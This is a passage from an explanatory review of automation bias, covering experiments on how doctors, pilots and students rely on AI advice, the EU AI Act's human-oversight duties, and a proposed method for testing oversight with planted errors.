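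Later work suggests less artificial ways to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people could verify an AI's data analysis better when it was split into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. People also relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution worked better. Hiding part of the reasoning to make people think may therefore also hide the step where they would have found the mistake.

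### Reasons against the AI's answer

Explanations usually support the AI's answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, the AI might suggest a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention symptoms that could indicate another condition.

The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written cases. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

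The researchers therefore showed some participants counter-explanations only when their trust was 9 or 10. At those moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than among people who received no counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. The sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so people weren't just rejecting more advice.

Counter-explanations worked less well when everyone saw them on every problem. With an overconfident AI, high-trust users who always saw them did worse than users who never saw them. The high-trust users may have stopped reading the explanations closely, as people seem to do with a fixed disclaimer.

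The reasons may not account for the whole effect, because a ten-second pause after the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high, without adding any information. When trust was low, showing a message that "the AI is thinking" before the advice did not help, but supporting explanations led users to reject good advice less often.

This is promising, but the groups had only 20 or 30 people, and the main comparisons cover only moments of high or low trust. Trust changed during the experiment, partly in response to the explanations, so the people in those comparisons may have differed in other ways. The procedure is also awkward to use, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour and a real system would have to keep asking users how much they trusted the AI. Few users learn the right answer after every decision, and without that feedback their trust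 might develop quite differently.

### Recommending one treatment or ruling some out

Another option is to make the advice less directive. A doctor who sees several possible treatments, or only a list of treatments to avoid, still has to choose the treatment, which should leave more room for independent judgment.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The physicians treated up to six difficult written cases. Each physician saw the same kind of AI advice on every case except one, chosen at random, which had no AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

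| Advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made the best decisions when they saw a single recommendation, the most directive of the three formats. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), even though the recommendations were often poor. None of the three formats differed significantly from having no AI, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

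Physicians given a single recommendation still overrelied on it to some extent. They chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But they tended to adjust poor recommendations, for example by choosing the next level of fluid or medication, and these adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the recommendation. This benefit would not be measured by counting how often physicians accepted or rejected the advice.

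A list of treatments to avoid could do harm by ruling out a good one. When the list was poor, physicians who saw it chose a treatment on it in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for physicians without AI. Twenty-three participants also commented that they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

A few physicians, most of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the AI had made them reconsider the case. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." This sounds a lot like accountability, but it is one comment, and the experiment did not test that explanation. A single recommendation may also have been quicker for physicians to understand, leaving them more attention for the patient.

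Less directive advice has worked better elsewhere. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. But in Manzey and colleagues' own experiment with 56 engineering students, automation bias occurred whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair after the student agreed. The effect of a format is therefore hard to predict without testing it on the task in question.

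### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Some of the clearest evidence about messages and procedures comes from a small training experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

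All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. The study therefore compared a warning alone with the same warning plus experience of failure.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The analysis included 23 students, so these percentages are roughly 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

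When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the difference almost disappeared, with 22% and 18% failing to notice it. The warned students seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

Students who had experienced missed alarms learned to watch for them, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

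Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it could fail. But they did not check the system more when the aid was silent. Training would therefore have to include each important kind of failure. For example, a recruiter who has seen software overlook a qualification may not start looking for bias against a group.

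More checking doesn't prevent every error either. About 20% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that such people either discount the evidence and trust the aid instead, or look at the evidence without taking it in. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Experience of failure did greatly reduce one kind of error, so that conclusion holds only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

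Both groups of students practised for the same time, so encountering failures didn't lengthen the training. An employer would still have to build realistic exercises with planted errors. The students took the test in the same session as their training, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

### Other direct comparisons

In the few other experiments that included both a message and a procedure, the procedure did not always work better. In Skitka's flight study, teaching students about automation errors reduced commission errors, but adding a "Verify" prompt or a second crew member did not.

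In Bo and colleagues' chatbot experiment, leaving out the final answer reduced overreliance more than a disclaimer did, but it also led people to reject more good advice. In the jar-estimation task, people who had to work out the final answer themselves accepted good and bad advice equally often.

None of these experiments compared warning people with making them answer before they see the advice. Researchers could do so by giving half of the participants a warning and, independently, making half of them answer first. This would also show whether a warning reduces overreliance further when people already have to answer first. Most of the advice should be right, as it is with a useful AI, and the sample should be large enough to detect a small increase in underreliance.

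## Do the findings hold for professionals and for legally required oversight?

Professionals also follow wrong AI advice, even after years of experience. Researchers know less about how often they do so at work, and know little about whether a warning or reminder would help them. European law nevertheless relies on people to oversee AI systems. From December 2027, it will also require the makers of some systems to help those people stay aware of automation bias.

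### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most participants in the experiments on warnings and reminders were students or people recruited online. Vicente and Matute's participants imagined that they were clinicians, but their mistakes could not harm any patients. Real clinicians know more and have more to lose, which should make them more careful, but they also have other patients waiting and may have used the same software for years, which could make them less careful. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for any particular workplace.

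The AI in experiments also makes errors much more often than most systems people use at work. The AI was wrong about 17% of the tissue samples and about half of the hotel reviews. Researchers plant this many errors because they would otherwise have too few to analyze. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, a participant who judges 50 cases has a 78% chance of never seeing an error.

Frequent AI errors can teach participants to be careful. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had only heard a warning became much better at noticing faults the aid had missed after they experienced a single real failure. People whose AI is almost always right see few errors, so they may overrely more than people in experiments do. Warnings are also more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate, because users have more good advice to reject by mistake. A warning that slightly improved decisions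 in the laboratory could therefore worsen decisions at work.

Experiments may also encourage overreliance by giving people long runs of similar cases. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people. Participants read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants read all 50 in one session, while others read five at a time in ten sessions at least an hour apart.

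In the single session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also sped up, from about 24 seconds per biography to about 10. They may have become careless, or they may have come to trust the AI more, which could happen at work too. If the long session caused the rise, short sessions should have prevented it, but overreliance fell slightly only among people who saw no explanations of the AI's predictions. It still rose among people who saw them.

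Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the question open. The short sessions may not have been less tiring, since participants complained about how many there were. The researchers also calculated the trends from group averages, which makes the trends look more certain than they are. With that method, people in short sessions overrelied significantly more (p < 0.001), but a comparison of individual participants found no significant difference (p = 0.21).

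Long runs of similar decisions are realistic for some jobs but not others. A radiologist in a screening programme may read dozens of similar images in a row, while a manager may hire only twice a year.

### Radiologists and other doctors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

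| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. On these averages, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

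The two columns cover different mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without AI, which could explain part of the gap. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The study shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

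Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues that did include reading without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The cancers they missed when using the AI were omission errors, like those of the students who stopped watching the gauges when the aid was silent. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

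Doctors can still do better with an AI that sometimes misleads them. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%, without an increase in cancers found between screenings. Because the trial compared two complete ways of working, it shows that radiologists and this AI worked well together, but not how often the radiologists caught its mistakes.

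Professionals may also reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little. If they dismissed correct suggestions, a warning about AI errors could have led them to dismiss more.

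None of these studies tested whether a warning or a responsibility reminder changes what professionals do, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. More recently, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Physicians who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free suggestions. The course was far more thorough than a one-line disclaimer, but it did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, since, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

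Short experiments also can't show how people change over months of use. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, people who oversee an AI could get worse at catching its errors the longer they use it, and reminders of responsibility would not restore those skills.

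### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Kupfer and colleagues cited in their reminder to job screeners, already restricts fully automated decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that it allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person affected consents. They also say that the article leaves unclear how much a human must contribute, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision.

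In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score. If so, Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the decision counts as automated even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. A loan officer who approves every recommendation unread might therefore not satisfy Article 22, even if the screen displays a reminder that the decision is the officer's.

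Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped this proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider GDPR reform in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The existing article applies until the negotiations produce a new law.

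The AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company might provide a screening tool that a hospital deploys.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Already applies |
| Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
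| Article 26: assign oversight to competent people | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later one applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including most medical devices that use AI. Both dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 to postpone these duties. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation softened Article 4, which now says organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy.

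The European Commission's current text of Article 14 requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, understand its limitations, and interpret and override its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

When an AI identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight study, but the crew members were students who worked side by side and could each leave the checking to the other. Separate confirmation may work better if neither person knows what the other decided.

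### Is awareness enough?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame for its errors to the employee who approved them.

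Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Much of the research on human oversight comes from artificial experiments, which may exaggerate how badly people do at work. Even if they do, the case for requiring evidence that oversight works in practice is no weaker, because experiments that are a poor guide to practice can't show that it works either.

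Some failures are also invisible to individual overseers, however careful they are. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors, who saw one patient at a time, could not easily have worked out these figures. Nobody could have warned them accurately about the system's errors until someone measured the error rate.

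Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. The duty falls on providers, but deployers control many of the causes of that bias. For example, a software company can display a warning, but it can't give a radiologist more time for each scan. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as only a requirement to display a notice.

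The duty would also be hard to enforce. A regulator can't observe awareness directly, and a single wrong decision doesn't show automation bias. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. For example, if an employer interviews three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would fail a software company's test that requires at least 80%. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the software company's threshold.

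The duty could even encourage underreliance. A provider that fears a fine for overreliance has a reason to make users doubt its system, because the harm from rejecting good advice falls mainly on the deployer and the people affected by the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines decide.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the duty. Warnings take little effort to give, and Article 14 is about people's own tendency to over-rely, which a typical chatbot disclaimer doesn't mention. Skitka's training on automation errors covered that tendency and reduced commission errors, though far from completely. We don't know whether professionals would respond the same way months later.

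In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions, showing them how probable each AI output is and teaching them how the system reasons. His experiment tested none of these measures.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must therefore do more than raise awareness if awareness alone doesn't work. Article 14 allows for measures built into the system. For example, a provider could require users to record their own answer before they see the AI's. The awareness duty would do the most harm if a provider could display a warning and claim to have dealt with automation bias.

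### Testing a real oversight scheme

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, although they expect lawmakers to consider this too expensive. A bank could test its loan officers this way by mixing past applications into their normal work. The bank would need applications for which the right answer is reliably known, for example from a panel of experts, and would replace the AI's recommendation with a wrong one in some of them. Because the applications are old, no customer would lose a loan if an officer accepted a planted error.

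The bank could randomly assign some officers to see a responsibility reminder, some to decide before seeing the recommendation and some to work as usual. The test should last for months to show whether any effect fades. Officers may check more carefully if they know that the bank plants errors, so the bank should give every group the same information about the test. If the planted errors alone improve checking, the bank should keep planting them.

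Counting how often officers override the AI would be easier than planting errors, but much less informative. Sánchez proposes studying override rates in hospitals, but notes that a rate near zero can mean either that people accept everything or that the AI is almost always right. Planted errors distinguish between these explanations.

The planted errors should include unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people did not generally follow an algorithm's advice, but were more likely to follow negative advice about members of a stereotyped ethnic minority. An average over all applicants could hide this pattern, so the bank could test for it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity.

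How many planted errors would the bank need? Suppose its officers normally accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The number of planted errors for each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

This assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. If each officer sees ten planted errors and the correlation between the same officer's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed rises to about 670 per group, or 67 officers. A large bank could supply that many officers, but a small one would have to join with other banks.

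Measuring underreliance takes many more cases. If the AI is right about 95 of every 100 applications, a ten-percentage-point fall in overreliance prevents 0.5 wrong decisions per 100 applications (5 × 10%). A rise in underreliance of just over half a percentage point would cancel this gain, because it affects the other 95. If officers normally reject 5% of right recommendations, the bank would need about 28,000 right recommendations per group to detect such a small rise, or roughly 420 per officer. It would need even more after allowing for similarity between decisions by the same officer.

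Officers might review that many applications in a few months, but the bank would also have to know the right decision on each one. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so for part of the sample it would have to pay experts to judge the applications without seeing the AI's recommendation.
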